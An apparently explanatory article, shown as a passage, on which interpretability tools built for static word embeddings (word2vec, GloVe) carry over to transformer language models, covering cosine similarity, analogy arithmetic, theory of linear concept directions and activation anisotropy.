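# From Word Embeddings to Large Language Models: Which Interpretability Methods Carry Over

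## Word vectors, transformers and the tools built for word vectors

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "invoice". The older practice of giving each word an arbitrary index number could not express such similarities. Word embeddings go back to the 1980s. In 2013, researchers at Google published word2vec, a program that reduced the computation needed and could learn vectors from billions of words in a day. These embeddings are static, meaning that a word like "bank" has the same vector in every sentence.

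Large language models also begin by turning text into vectors. The transformer, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, then computes a new vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, taking the surrounding text into account. Interpretability is the study of what such a model has learned and how it produces its output. Some of its tools date from the years of static embeddings, roughly 2013 to 2019, when a researcher could examine a whole model by looking up entries in a table. Some of those tools still give sound answers when applied to large language models, but others mislead. Telling them apart requires knowing how static embeddings and transformer vectors are produced.

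### How word2vec and GloVe learn a table

Most of the computation in earlier neural language models took place in a nonlinear hidden layer. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed that layer, which made the model cruder but let them train it on far more text. The model came in two versions. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle, while skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the middle one.

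Take skip-gram on the sentence "the river burst its bank after heavy rain", with "bank" in the middle and a window of two words on each side. The training pairs are bank–burst, bank–its, bank–after and bank–heavy. For each pair the model computes the probability of finding the outer word *o* near the centre word *c*:

p(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c)

Here v_c is the vector of the centre word, u_o is a second vector that every word has for its role as a neighbour, and the dot stands for the dot product: multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results. The sum below the line runs over the whole vocabulary, 100,000 to 10 million words, which makes every step expensive. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with a cheaper task that they called negative sampling.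 The model now has to tell the true neighbour from a few words *n* drawn at random, by making this quantity large:

log σ(u_o · v_c) + Σ_n log σ(−u_n · v_c)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a large corpus, two to five random words per true pair are enough. Each step moves v_c towards the neighbour vector of a word that appeared nearby and away from those of the random words. "Tea" and "coffee" share many neighbours ("cup", "hot", "drink"), so their vectors get many of the same updates and end up close together, even though the program is given no definitions.

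Very common words would dominate this process, so the program skips most of their occurrences. It skips each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1 percent of the text loses about 97 percent of its occurrences.

The training pairs don't record word order. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues call this an inherent limitation, along with the fact that the vectors for "Air" and "Canada" can't be combined to get the airline "Air Canada". To handle such phrases, they found frequent ones and treated each as a single word. The best-known public table, released with Google's *word2vec*, therefore includes phrases as well as words. It has 3 million entries of 300 numbers each, learned from about 100 billion words of news. Cultural Cartography, a site that documents the table for other researchers,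 quotes Mikolov as saying that the team made it with CBOW in about nine hours on one multi-core machine.

Stanford NLP's *GloVe*, short for Global Vectors and first released in 2014, counts before it learns. The program passes once through the corpus and records how often each pair of words occurs close together. Its designers started from ratios of these counts. "Ice" occurs near "solid" more often than near "gas", and "steam" the reverse; both often occur near "water" and rarely near "fashion". Dividing the probabilities for "ice" by those for "steam" cancels what the two words share and leaves a large number for "solid", a small one for "gas", and something near 1 for "water" and "fashion". GloVe fits its vectors so that the dot product of two words matches the logarithm of their co-occurrence probability. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, and so, approximately:

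(v_ice − v_steam) · u_solid = log [ P(solid | ice) / P(solid | steam) ]

The difference between two word vectors therefore has a meaning of its own, in this case something like solid versus gas. Most of the tools below use this. Stanford NLP released new GloVe tables as recently as July 2025, including one with 1.2 million words learned from 220 billion tokens.

The two programs have different training procedures, but both learn only from how often pairs of words occur together, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Both also produce a matrix with one row per word, and a user needs to keep only that matrix after training.

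### Cosine similarity

The standard way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. Suppose that a toy table gives each word only two numbers: river (3, 4), lake (4, 3), invoice (−4, 3). Each of these vectors has length 5. For river and lake the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and 24/25 gives a cosine of 0.96. For river and invoice it is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular. Lake and invoice score −0.28. A vector (6, 8) would have a cosine of exactly 1 with river, because it points the same way and cosine ignores length.

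Scores in real word-vector tables are lower. In Google's published sample output, the closest word to "france" is "spain" at 0.68, followed by "belgium" at 0.67 and "netherlands" at 0.65. (The program labels this column "Cosine distance", but higher means closer.) No single cosine counts as similar in every table, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same table.

### The tools

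Nearest-neighbour search compares one word's row with every other row and lists the closest words, as in the "france" example. It can turn up words few people know. In GloVe, the neighbours of "frog" include "toad" and "lizard", but also "litoria", a genus of frogs, and "leptodactylidae", a family of frogs.

Analogy arithmetic treats a relation between words as a vector difference that can be added to any word's vector. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues computed vector("biggest") − vector("big") + vector("small") and looked up the nearest word by cosine, excluding the three words in the question. Well-trained vectors give "smallest". If the differences from "woman" to "man", from "queen" to "king" and from "sister" to "brother" are roughly equal, their average is a concept direction, along which one property varies, in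 this case gender.

Association tests measure bias in word vectors by scoring how much closer one set of words lies to an attribute than another set does. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). A test can measure, for example, whether the names of flowers lie nearer to pleasant words than the names of insects do. If it reveals an unwanted association, an engineer can try to remove the bias direction by subtracting the part of each word vector that lies along it. Removing the gender direction, for instance, means that "nurse" and "surgeon" no longer differ along it.

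Sparse recoding rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a much larger learned dictionary, in the hope that a person can say what each entry represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the sparse autoencoders now used on large language models back to decades of work on sparse coding.

A linear map carries vectors from one space into another. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) used one for translation in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*. They used a list of words with known translations to fit a single matrix that turns, for example, the vector for a Spanish word into something close to the vector for its English translation. They then applied the matrix to words outside the list.

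### One sentence through a transformer

We can follow the sentence "The boat drifted to the river bank" through Qwen3-8B, an open model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025. The steps are in the same order as in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 151,936 entries for this model. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer ones are split into several. We assume the text here becomes seven tokens. For each token, the model looks up a row of 4,096 numbers in its input embedding table. This lookup works as it did for word vectors in 2013, so the model fetches the same row for "bank" here as it would in "The cheque cleared at the bank".

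Each of the seven rows then becomes the start of a residual stream, a running vector at that token's position. The model has 36 layers, and every layer adds its output to the running vectors instead of replacing them. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, which the literature also calls a multilayer perceptron or MLP. (Before each part the model rescales the vector to a standard size.)

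Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of heads that work side by side, 32 per layer in this model. For the position i, a head computes a weight for every position j up to and including i:

a_ij = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d )

The query q_i and the key k_j are the vectors at positions i and j, each multiplied by its own learned matrix. d is the size of the head (128 here), and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head multiplies the vector at each position j by a further pair of learned matrices, takes the weighted sum, and adds it to the stream at position i. If a head working at "bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.7, most of what it adds there comes from "river". The sentence about the cheque doesn't contain "river", so the same head adds something else, and the two vectors for "bank" differ from the first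 layer onwards.

In this type of model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the sentence were "The boat drifted to the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" could not contain information from "river", which comes later. Later positions would have to combine the two words. Someone who looks for a word's meaning at that word's own position can therefore miss it. Older models such as BERT and RoBERTa attend in both directions.

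The MLP works on one position at a time. In its basic form it is

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

The matrix W_in turns the 4,096 numbers into 12,288, the function g acts on each separately, and W_out maps the result back to 4,096. (Qwen3 uses a variant with an extra gate.) Researchers call the 12,288 intermediate values neurons. One common reading treats the MLP as a memory, in which each column of W_in detects a pattern and the matching row of W_out holds what to add when the pattern is present. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

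Adding up all the steps gives the vector at any position after ℓ layers:

x_ℓ = x_0 + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to ℓ

The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation. After layer 36, the model multiplies the activation at the last position, "bank", by the unembedding, a second table with one vector per token. This gives 151,936 scores, one for each possible next token, which softmax turns into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

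The literature often calls the running vectors embeddings too. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) avoid the word in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* because they believe that part of the stream at one position is often reserved for information about other tokens. By the middle layers, the vector at "bank" may also hold information about the boat, the grammar of the sentence and what word comes next, whereas "embedding" suggests a description of "bank" alone.

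"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also analyzes a transformer with no layers. The model looks up a token's row in the input table and multiplies it by the unembedding. Because it sees only the current token, it can at best reproduce how often each token follows each other token, so "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". This model closely resembles skip-gram, which also has two vectors per word and predicts from their dot product. The product of the two tables remains as one term in every larger transformer, where it supplies word-pair statistics that the layers leave out. A large language model therefore contains something like word2vec, with additional layers between the two tables.

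### The static table inside the model

The input table of a language model is an ordinary static embedding, and tools built for word vectors work on it. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) grouped the 50,265 token vectors in RoBERTa-base's input table, each with 768 numbers, into 200 clusters by position alone. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly because these held only symbols and fragments of words. Of the rest, they list 67 as clearly united by meaning, with themes such as family members, body parts, time zones and words for smells. They identified the themes by eye, but a second study using measures from psychology, such as how pleasant people find a word, also suggested that the clusters reflect meaning.

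Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, ran a test closer to the association tests. They applied a method developed for word2vec to the input tables of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they built a concept direction by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of antonyms. They then computed the cosine between each direction and the vectors of 301 words, and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale, which is a respectable match for such noisy ratings.

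These results apply to the embedding table, where the model's computation begins. Kozlowski and colleagues see this as an advantage because the table's weights are fixed, so any structure in them affects how the model processes every text. But because the table is only the starting point, studying it doesn't show what the layers do with that structure.

### Size is not the obstacle

The numbers do not support the idea that tools built for word vectors fail on large language models because the models are too big.

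| Collection | Vectors | Numbers in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 3,000,000 | 300 | 900 million |
| GloVe, largest Common Crawl table | 2,200,000 | 300 | 660 million |
| RoBERTa-base, input table | 50,265 | 768 | 39 million |
| Qwen3-8B, input table | 151,936 | 4,096 | 622 million |
| Qwen3-8B, activations for one text of 1,000 tokens | 36,000 | 4,096 | 147 million |

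The input table of a model with 8 billion parameters holds fewer numbers than the table of word vectors Google released in 2013. The model produces one vector per token after each of its 36 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 36,000 vectors, which together hold even fewer numbers than the input table. An ordinary computer can search them in an instant.

But the 36,000 vectors belong to that one text. Another text gives another 36,000, and by the seventh text the total exceeds the size of Google's table. Nobody can print and read the vectors for every possible text, because there are too many texts. A vocabulary of 151,936 tokens allows about 23 billion different two-token texts, each of which can give its second token a different set of activations, and the model accepts texts of more than 30,000 tokens.

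Qwen reports that the model has 8.2 billion parameters, of which 6.95 billion are outside the embeddings. The other 1.25 billion are split equally between the input embedding table and the unembedding. Word2vec therefore has no counterpart for about 85 percent of the model's parameters.

### What the old tools take for granted

The tools listed above rely on five features of a static table that their users seldom had reason to state.

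A nearest-neighbour search for "bank" assumes that the word has a single vector. In a static embedding table it does, so the search has a definite answer, but that one vector has to represent both the financial institution and the riverside. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) notes this defect for all words with several senses. In a transformer, the user must first choose a sentence, a position and a layer, and each choice can change the neighbours.

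For cosine similarity to be informative, unrelated words should score near zero, so that a high score stands out, and scores should reflect meaning rather than quirks of the vector space. Static word vectors meet these conditions only roughly. Stanford NLP describes broad patterns in GloVe's values that follow word frequency and probably have no linguistic origin, and Ethayarajh cites earlier work which found that skip-gram vectors do not spread evenly in all directions. An association test averages cosines, so whatever distorts them also distorts its result.

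Analogy arithmetic and the removal of a bias direction both assume that a concept has the same direction for different words, so that the gender direction computed from "king" and "queen" also applies to "nurse". They work best if that direction carries little besides gender, which is doubtful even in a table of word vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues found that their 28 directions overlap so much that three dimensions hold 40 to 55 percent of the variation, which means that a change along soft–hard also moves a word along kind–cruel. In a transformer, a direction found at one layer or in one kind of text also may not be the right one in another.

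Word embeddings have a finite list of vectors, so an auditor of word2vec can check all 3 million rows for a given association and know that the check is complete. Researchers can also test linear maps and learned dictionaries on every word in the vocabulary. With activations, they can test only a sample of texts, which can miss the unusual input on which a model behaves badly.

Finally, word2vec computes nothing beyond its table of vectors. Everything it has learned about a word is in that word's row, so if an engineer deletes a property from the row, every program that uses the table gets the altered row. A transformer keeps computing after the lookup, so a later layer may restore a property that someone removed from the input, or make no use of one that is plainly visible in the activations. Researchers can also credit the layers with information that the words alone supply. *World Properties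 without World Models* (March 2026) revisits four published cases in which researchers had read facts about the world, such as the location of a place or the year of a person's death, out of a language model's activations, and tries the same with static word vectors. These vectors predicted coordinates and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entities, which keep a person separate from the words in the person's name, matched a 2.8-billion-parameter model on coordinates and a 7-billion-parameter model on year of death. Static vectors have no layers, so reading a property out of a model's activations is weak evidence about what its layers compute until someone has tried the same test on static vectors.

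## Theory: why concepts become directions, and where the proofs stop

Word2vec is trained only to tell a word's real neighbours from random words. Although this objective doesn't involve analogies, the difference between the learned vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "king" and "queen". Researchers can now derive this regularity for word vectors from how often words occur together. They have proved much less about large language models, and the main results concern the last layer.

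### The table behind word2vec

The derivation starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Suppose "river" and "bank" each make up one word in 10,000. By chance they would form one word pair in 100 million. If they actually form one in 10 million, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. PMI is 0 for a pair that occurs as often as chance predicts, and negative for a pair that occurs less often than that.

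Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec approximates a table of such values without ever building it. They looked at what a single pair of words contributes to the training objective. Let x be the dot product of the two vectors, n the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, m the number of times it would occur by chance, and k the number of random words drawn for each true neighbour. The contribution is

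n log σ(x) + k m log σ(−x)

The first part grows with x and the second part shrinks. The sum is largest where the two effects balance, at eˣ = n / (k m), which means

x = log(n / m) − log k = PMI − log k

The best dot product for any pair is therefore its PMI minus a constant.

This is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words has about 36 billion pairs, and vectors of a few hundred numbers can't fit them all, so word2vec has to approximate. When Levy and Goldberg instead compressed a PMI table directly with standard linear algebra, after replacing its negative values with zero, the resulting vectors were at least as good as word2vec's at judging similarity but worse at analogies. They suspected this was because word2vec gives frequent pairs more weight.

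Eleven years later, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which compromise word2vec comes close to. They simplified the training objective in two ways: they replaced it with a polynomial that is accurate for small dot products, and they chose weights that make every pair of words count equally. The program then compresses a slightly different table:

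M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M is almost the same as PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts. For pairs that never occur together, PMI is minus infinity, whereas M is −2.

A symmetric table like M is a sum of patterns, called eigenvectors. Each pattern gives every word a score. The pattern's contribution to the cell for two words is the product of their scores times the pattern's strength (its eigenvalue). Karkada and colleagues proved that a model with vectors of length 200 keeps the 200 strongest patterns. A word's vector consists of its scores on those patterns, each multiplied by the square root of the pattern's strength. (The model may also rotate all the vectors together, which changes no dot product.) The model learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first. On Wikipedia, the top three correspond to biography, government and geography,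 while the hundredth has no recognizable topic.

The simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly. With 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word, word2vec scored 68.0 percent on a standard set of analogy questions, and direct compression of M scored 66.3 percent. Compressing PMI with its negative values set to zero scored 50.6 percent, and compressing plain PMI scored 8.4 percent, because the procedure mostly fits pairs that almost never occur together. Karkada and colleagues didn't test GloVe, and their proof requires each word to have the same vector whether it is the centre word or a neighbour.

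In their analysis, a concept direction, such as the average difference between past-tense verbs and their "-ing" forms, is a mixture of the patterns. A handful of strong ones dominate it, several of them related to history or change over time. The differences for individual word pairs scatter around this average. Adding dimensions to the vectors at first captures more of what the pairs have in common, but later mostly adds noise.

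### A parallelogram from four words

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the differences between word vectors match. It assumes that a word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute independently affects which other words appear near that word. An example with four words is enough to show what follows from this.

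Suppose that two words which agree on royalty occur together 1.6 times as often as chance predicts, and two that differ on it 0.4 times as often. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 and 0.8. Independence means that we can multiply. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. Taking logarithms of all the ratios gives the PMI table:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
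|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.652 | 0.247 | −0.734 | −1.139 |
| queen | 0.247 | 0.652 | −1.139 | −0.734 |
| man | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.652 | 0.247 |
| woman | −1.139 | −0.734 | 0.247 | 0.652 |

Subtracting the row for "queen" from the row for "king" gives (0.405, −0.405, 0.405, −0.405), and subtracting "woman" from "man" gives the same four numbers. The logarithm turns the product of a royalty factor and a gender factor into a sum. "King" and "queen" have the same royalty term, so subtraction cancels it and leaves only the gender term.

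Without the logarithm, the two differences no longer match. In the raw ratios, the difference between "king" and "queen" is (0.64, −0.64, 0.16, −0.16), and the difference between "man" and "woman" is (0.16, −0.16, 0.64, −0.64). Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors computed from the logarithms of Wikipedia's co-occurrence ratios also completed more analogies than vectors computed from the ratios themselves.

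The table also compresses well. It contains one pattern for royalty, one for gender, and one that is the same for all four words and cancels in any subtraction. Leaving that last one out, the word vectors are

king (0.83, 0.45), queen (0.83, −0.45), man (−0.83, 0.45), woman (−0.83, −0.45)

and king − man + woman gives (0.83, −0.45), which is "queen". With twelve attributes instead of two there are 4,096 possible words, but the PMI table still contains at most 13 patterns. All analogies of this type hold exactly, however strong or weak the attributes are.

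The model explains why, as other researchers found in 2020, the analogies survive even if one removes the direct co-occurrences of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on from the training data. In the twelve-attribute model, this affects only 4,096 of almost 17 million cells. The rest of the table still records which words appear near male or female words, so the gender pattern barely changes. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked the corresponding cells for Wikipedia, accuracy hardly fell. In another test of the model, the analogies still worked after they added noise and deleted 85 percent of the words, which removes more than 97 percent of the table.

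Real words only partly fit the assumption. Korchinski and colleagues note that the several senses of a word like "bank" complicate its counts, and they leave out attributes that form hierarchies. How much this matters depends on the relation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which GloVe vectors scored 75 percent on one set of analogy questions and under 30 percent on a larger set with other relations. The derivation explains parallelograms where they occur but doesn't guarantee one for every pair of concepts.

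### A circle of months

Unlike gender and royalty, which take two values each, the time of year is continuous and repeats. The twelve months form a circle in the activations of several language models. Karkada and colleagues (2026) derived this circle from the single assumption that how often two months occur together in text, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March should then be as strongly linked as June and August. This is approximately true in Wikipedia, where the link weakens roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

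Under that assumption, each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is the row above it shifted by one place. The patterns in such a table are always waves. The strongest one rises and falls once a year, and it comes in two equally strong versions, a cosine and a sine, which peak three months apart. Month number m therefore gets the coordinates

( a cos(2πm/12), a sin(2πm/12) )

These coordinates place the months around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Weaker waves that repeat two or more times a year add further coordinates and bend the circle into a saddle. For historical years, which don't repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve. In the Wikipedia vectors, that curve has kinks at the two world wars, when so much happened that the years stopped being interchangeable.

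Karkada and colleagues compared the predictions with word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Both showed the circle of months and the curve of years. Gemma's activations also contained patterns unrelated to meaning. The activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because the model processes years digit by digit, and the strongest pattern among US state names separated two-token names from the others.

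The word vector for "May" lies off the circle formed by the other months because the month and the verb share a single vector. In Gemma, "May" was also out of place at every layer when the input was only the month's name. When the input was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain this fading because it covers only fixed vectors.

The circle of months is as robust as the parallelogram. It persists in the Wikipedia vectors even if you remove every co-occurrence of two months, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

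So a calendar or a map in a model's activations may come directly from the statistics of its training text. The same theory explains why a linear probe, a simple classifier or predictor trained on the vectors, can recover numbers such as years and latitudes. The probe takes a weighted sum of a few slow waves, which is close to a straight line. This fits the earlier finding that static word vectors predict the coordinates of places.

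The evidence for inheritance is strong but indirect. Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings. For Gemma, they show that their predictions closely match observations, but they don't prove that training a transformer must produce this match. They point to studies that found language models learn the statistics of word pairs early and more complicated regularities later. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction (2025)* applies Levy and Goldberg's style of analysis to next-token training and describes concepts as emerging from the principal components of the training data's statistics, which suggests a similar mechanism.

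### What softmax implies about the last layer

Like skip-gram, a transformer scores its candidates by a dot product, in this case between the last activation h(x), which depends on the whole text x, and a token's unembedding vector u. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum over the vocabulary, so

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = h(x) · (u_queen − u_king)

The difference between the unembedding vectors, u_queen − u_king, is therefore a direction that measures exactly how much more likely the model is to predict "queen" than "king". If u_woman − u_man is parallel to it, the same direction also measures how much more likely "woman" is than "man", and it can reasonably be called a gender direction.

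Park, Choe and Veitch built on this in 2024. As Lee and colleagues explain, they distinguished three meanings of "linear representation": the differences for all word pairs of a concept point the same way, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. To unite these, they needed a way to compare activations with unembedding vectors, and the ordinary dot product within either set isn't reliable for that. For example, the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we multiply the first number in every unembedding vector by 10 and divide the first number in every final activation by 10, all the scores stay the same, so the model's predictions do too. But the two vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98.

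*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes from changes of coordinates like this one that a good probe isn't automatically a good steering vector, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If the first number in every activation is multiplied by 10, a steering vector, which is added to activations, must also have its first number multiplied by 10 to keep its effect, while a probe must have its first number divided by 10.

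Park and colleagues' solution was the causal inner product, a choice of coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. In these coordinates, the same direction can be used to measure a concept and to change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates their criterion. A vector represents a concept if adding any positive amount of it to the activation makes the concept more probable in the output without changing the probability of any concept that can vary independently of it. In Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, Park and colleagues found suitable directions for gender, plurals, English–French translation and countries' capitals, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts.

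Researchers dispute how much the perpendicular angles prove. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Lee and colleagues cite critics who found near-perpendicular directions for random concepts as well, so the angle alone doesn't show that the model separates gender from language.

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the usual training setup promotes such directions. This setup combines a softmax over next tokens with a loss that falls as the model assigns higher probability to the token that actually came next. But their formula, like that of Park and colleagues, contains only the last activation, so the theorems don't apply to the earlier layers that compute it.

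Experiments find the clearest linear structure in those earlier layers. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle of a model and get worse towards the end. The same is true for political perspective. A study of six properties, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Probes for place and time reach full accuracy about halfway through. Researchers have proposed reasons why middle layers give better representations in general, but Lee and colleagues list the stronger *linear* structure there as an open problem.

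Where concept directions do form, they often fall short of parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a small network exactly. Its inputs vary in shape and colour, and the question is whether the step from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones. For a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, the cosine between the two steps ends up at

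(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x is the strength of the part of the inputs that depends on the *combination* of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs the network must learn. If either ratio is zero, the steps become perfectly parallel, as earlier theory predicts. If both are 0.25, the cosine stops at 0.6. Korchinski and colleagues' parallelogram similarly depends on royalty and gender contributing independently.

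Yang and colleagues also proved that the nonlinear functions inside a network make the steps less parallel. They found signs of this in Google's Gemma 4, where removing the effect of those functions made probes generalize better. A direction computed from one group of examples is therefore likely to fit another group less well, even if the concept is the same.

### Directions, circles and spirals

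The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularized the phrase in 2022 in their work on superposition, in which a model is thought to store more concepts than its space has dimensions. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In their classification, the largest group of papers assumes the hypothesis to justify a method, such as a probe or a steering vector.

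In its strong version, the hypothesis is that *all* the features a network uses are directions. Lee and colleagues collect several findings against this:

| What the model represents | Shape | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week, months | circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Chemical elements in the periodic table | spiral | Llama 3 70B |
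| Position of a token in a sequence | concentric layers | a GRU, an older type of network |

A single direction can't represent the cycle of months, because a line would put December and January at opposite ends although they are neighbours. A circle keeps them adjacent but needs two directions, for instance one from winter to summer and one from spring to autumn. This refutes the hypothesis if it means that every concept is one direction. Yao and colleagues note that the circle is compatible with a broader version, in which every concept occupies a flat subspace of one or more dimensions. The months do lie close to a flat plane, and the theory that predicts their circle is itself linear algebra. The narrower version matters more for practical work, because a tool that looks for one direction per concept will find at most part of a circle.

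The weak version is only that *some* features are directions. Plenty of evidence supports it, but Lee and colleagues object that it can't be falsified, because its defenders can say that any counterexample isn't one of the "some". It also doesn't predict which features will be directions.

Merullo and colleagues made progress on that question in 2025, with a method that recalls the linear maps between word-vector spaces. They took the activation for a subject, such as a country, at a middle layer and tried to fit a single matrix W and a vector b that turn it into the final-layer activation for the related object, such as the capital:

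h_object = W h_subject + b

In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but failed for those whose subjects and objects rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work found the same contrast between these two relations in models that had learned both well, so the lack of a linear map does not show that a model lacks the knowledge.

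This brings the argument back to counts of word pairs, now for models with billions of parameters. But Merullo and colleagues observed only a correlation. Lee and colleagues consider it unsettled whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear relation and whether it is the only factor.

### Stating a claim that a test can refute

Since the answer varies so much from case to case, Lee and colleagues propose that nobody should claim a linear representation without naming four things: the model, the layer or other location in it, the feature, and the dataset. The claim is then that some matrix W and vector b exist for which

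average over texts x in the dataset of loss( W h(x) + b, f(x) ) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation at that location, f(x) is the feature's true value, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. The claim must also specify ε.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg examined OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify the piece on a square as black or white from the model's activations were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear representation. Probes trained to classify the piece as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent reached 99 percent at the fourth layer, so the model did represent the board linearly, relative to the player to move.

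The result can also change with the dataset, as GloVe's scores on the two sets of analogy questions show, or with the model. Finding a direction in one language model is a reason to look for it in the model's successor, but someone has to repeat the test.

Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to say whether they are claiming that a linear probe can decode information about the feature from the activation, or that the model uses this information to produce its output. A probe can support only the first claim, because it may detect information that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and check that the output changes accordingly. With the Othello model, that would mean altering the activation so that one of the player's pieces is represented as the opponent's, and checking whether the model then predicts moves that are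 legal on the altered board.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes did. The tools built for word vectors test only whether information is present, because word2vec has no computation beyond its table of vectors that could use it.

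## Measurements: similarity between vectors inside a transformer

Cosine similarity needs no training or labelled examples, so it is usually the first tool that researchers carry over from word vectors to activations. *LLaCO* (2026) measured average cosines of 0.016 to 0.030 between random pairs of tokens in the input tables of eight models, including Qwen3-8B. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, however, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs of activations. That is higher than the cosine of 0.68 between "france" and "spain" in Google's word2vec sample.

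### A large shared part

Two activations of only two numbers each, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine of 0.98. The first number accounts for almost the whole score, even though it is the same in both vectors and so can't be used to distinguish them. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), which is called centring, leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The crowding of vectors into a narrow cone around a shared direction is called anisotropy, and the usual measure of it is the average cosine of random pairs.

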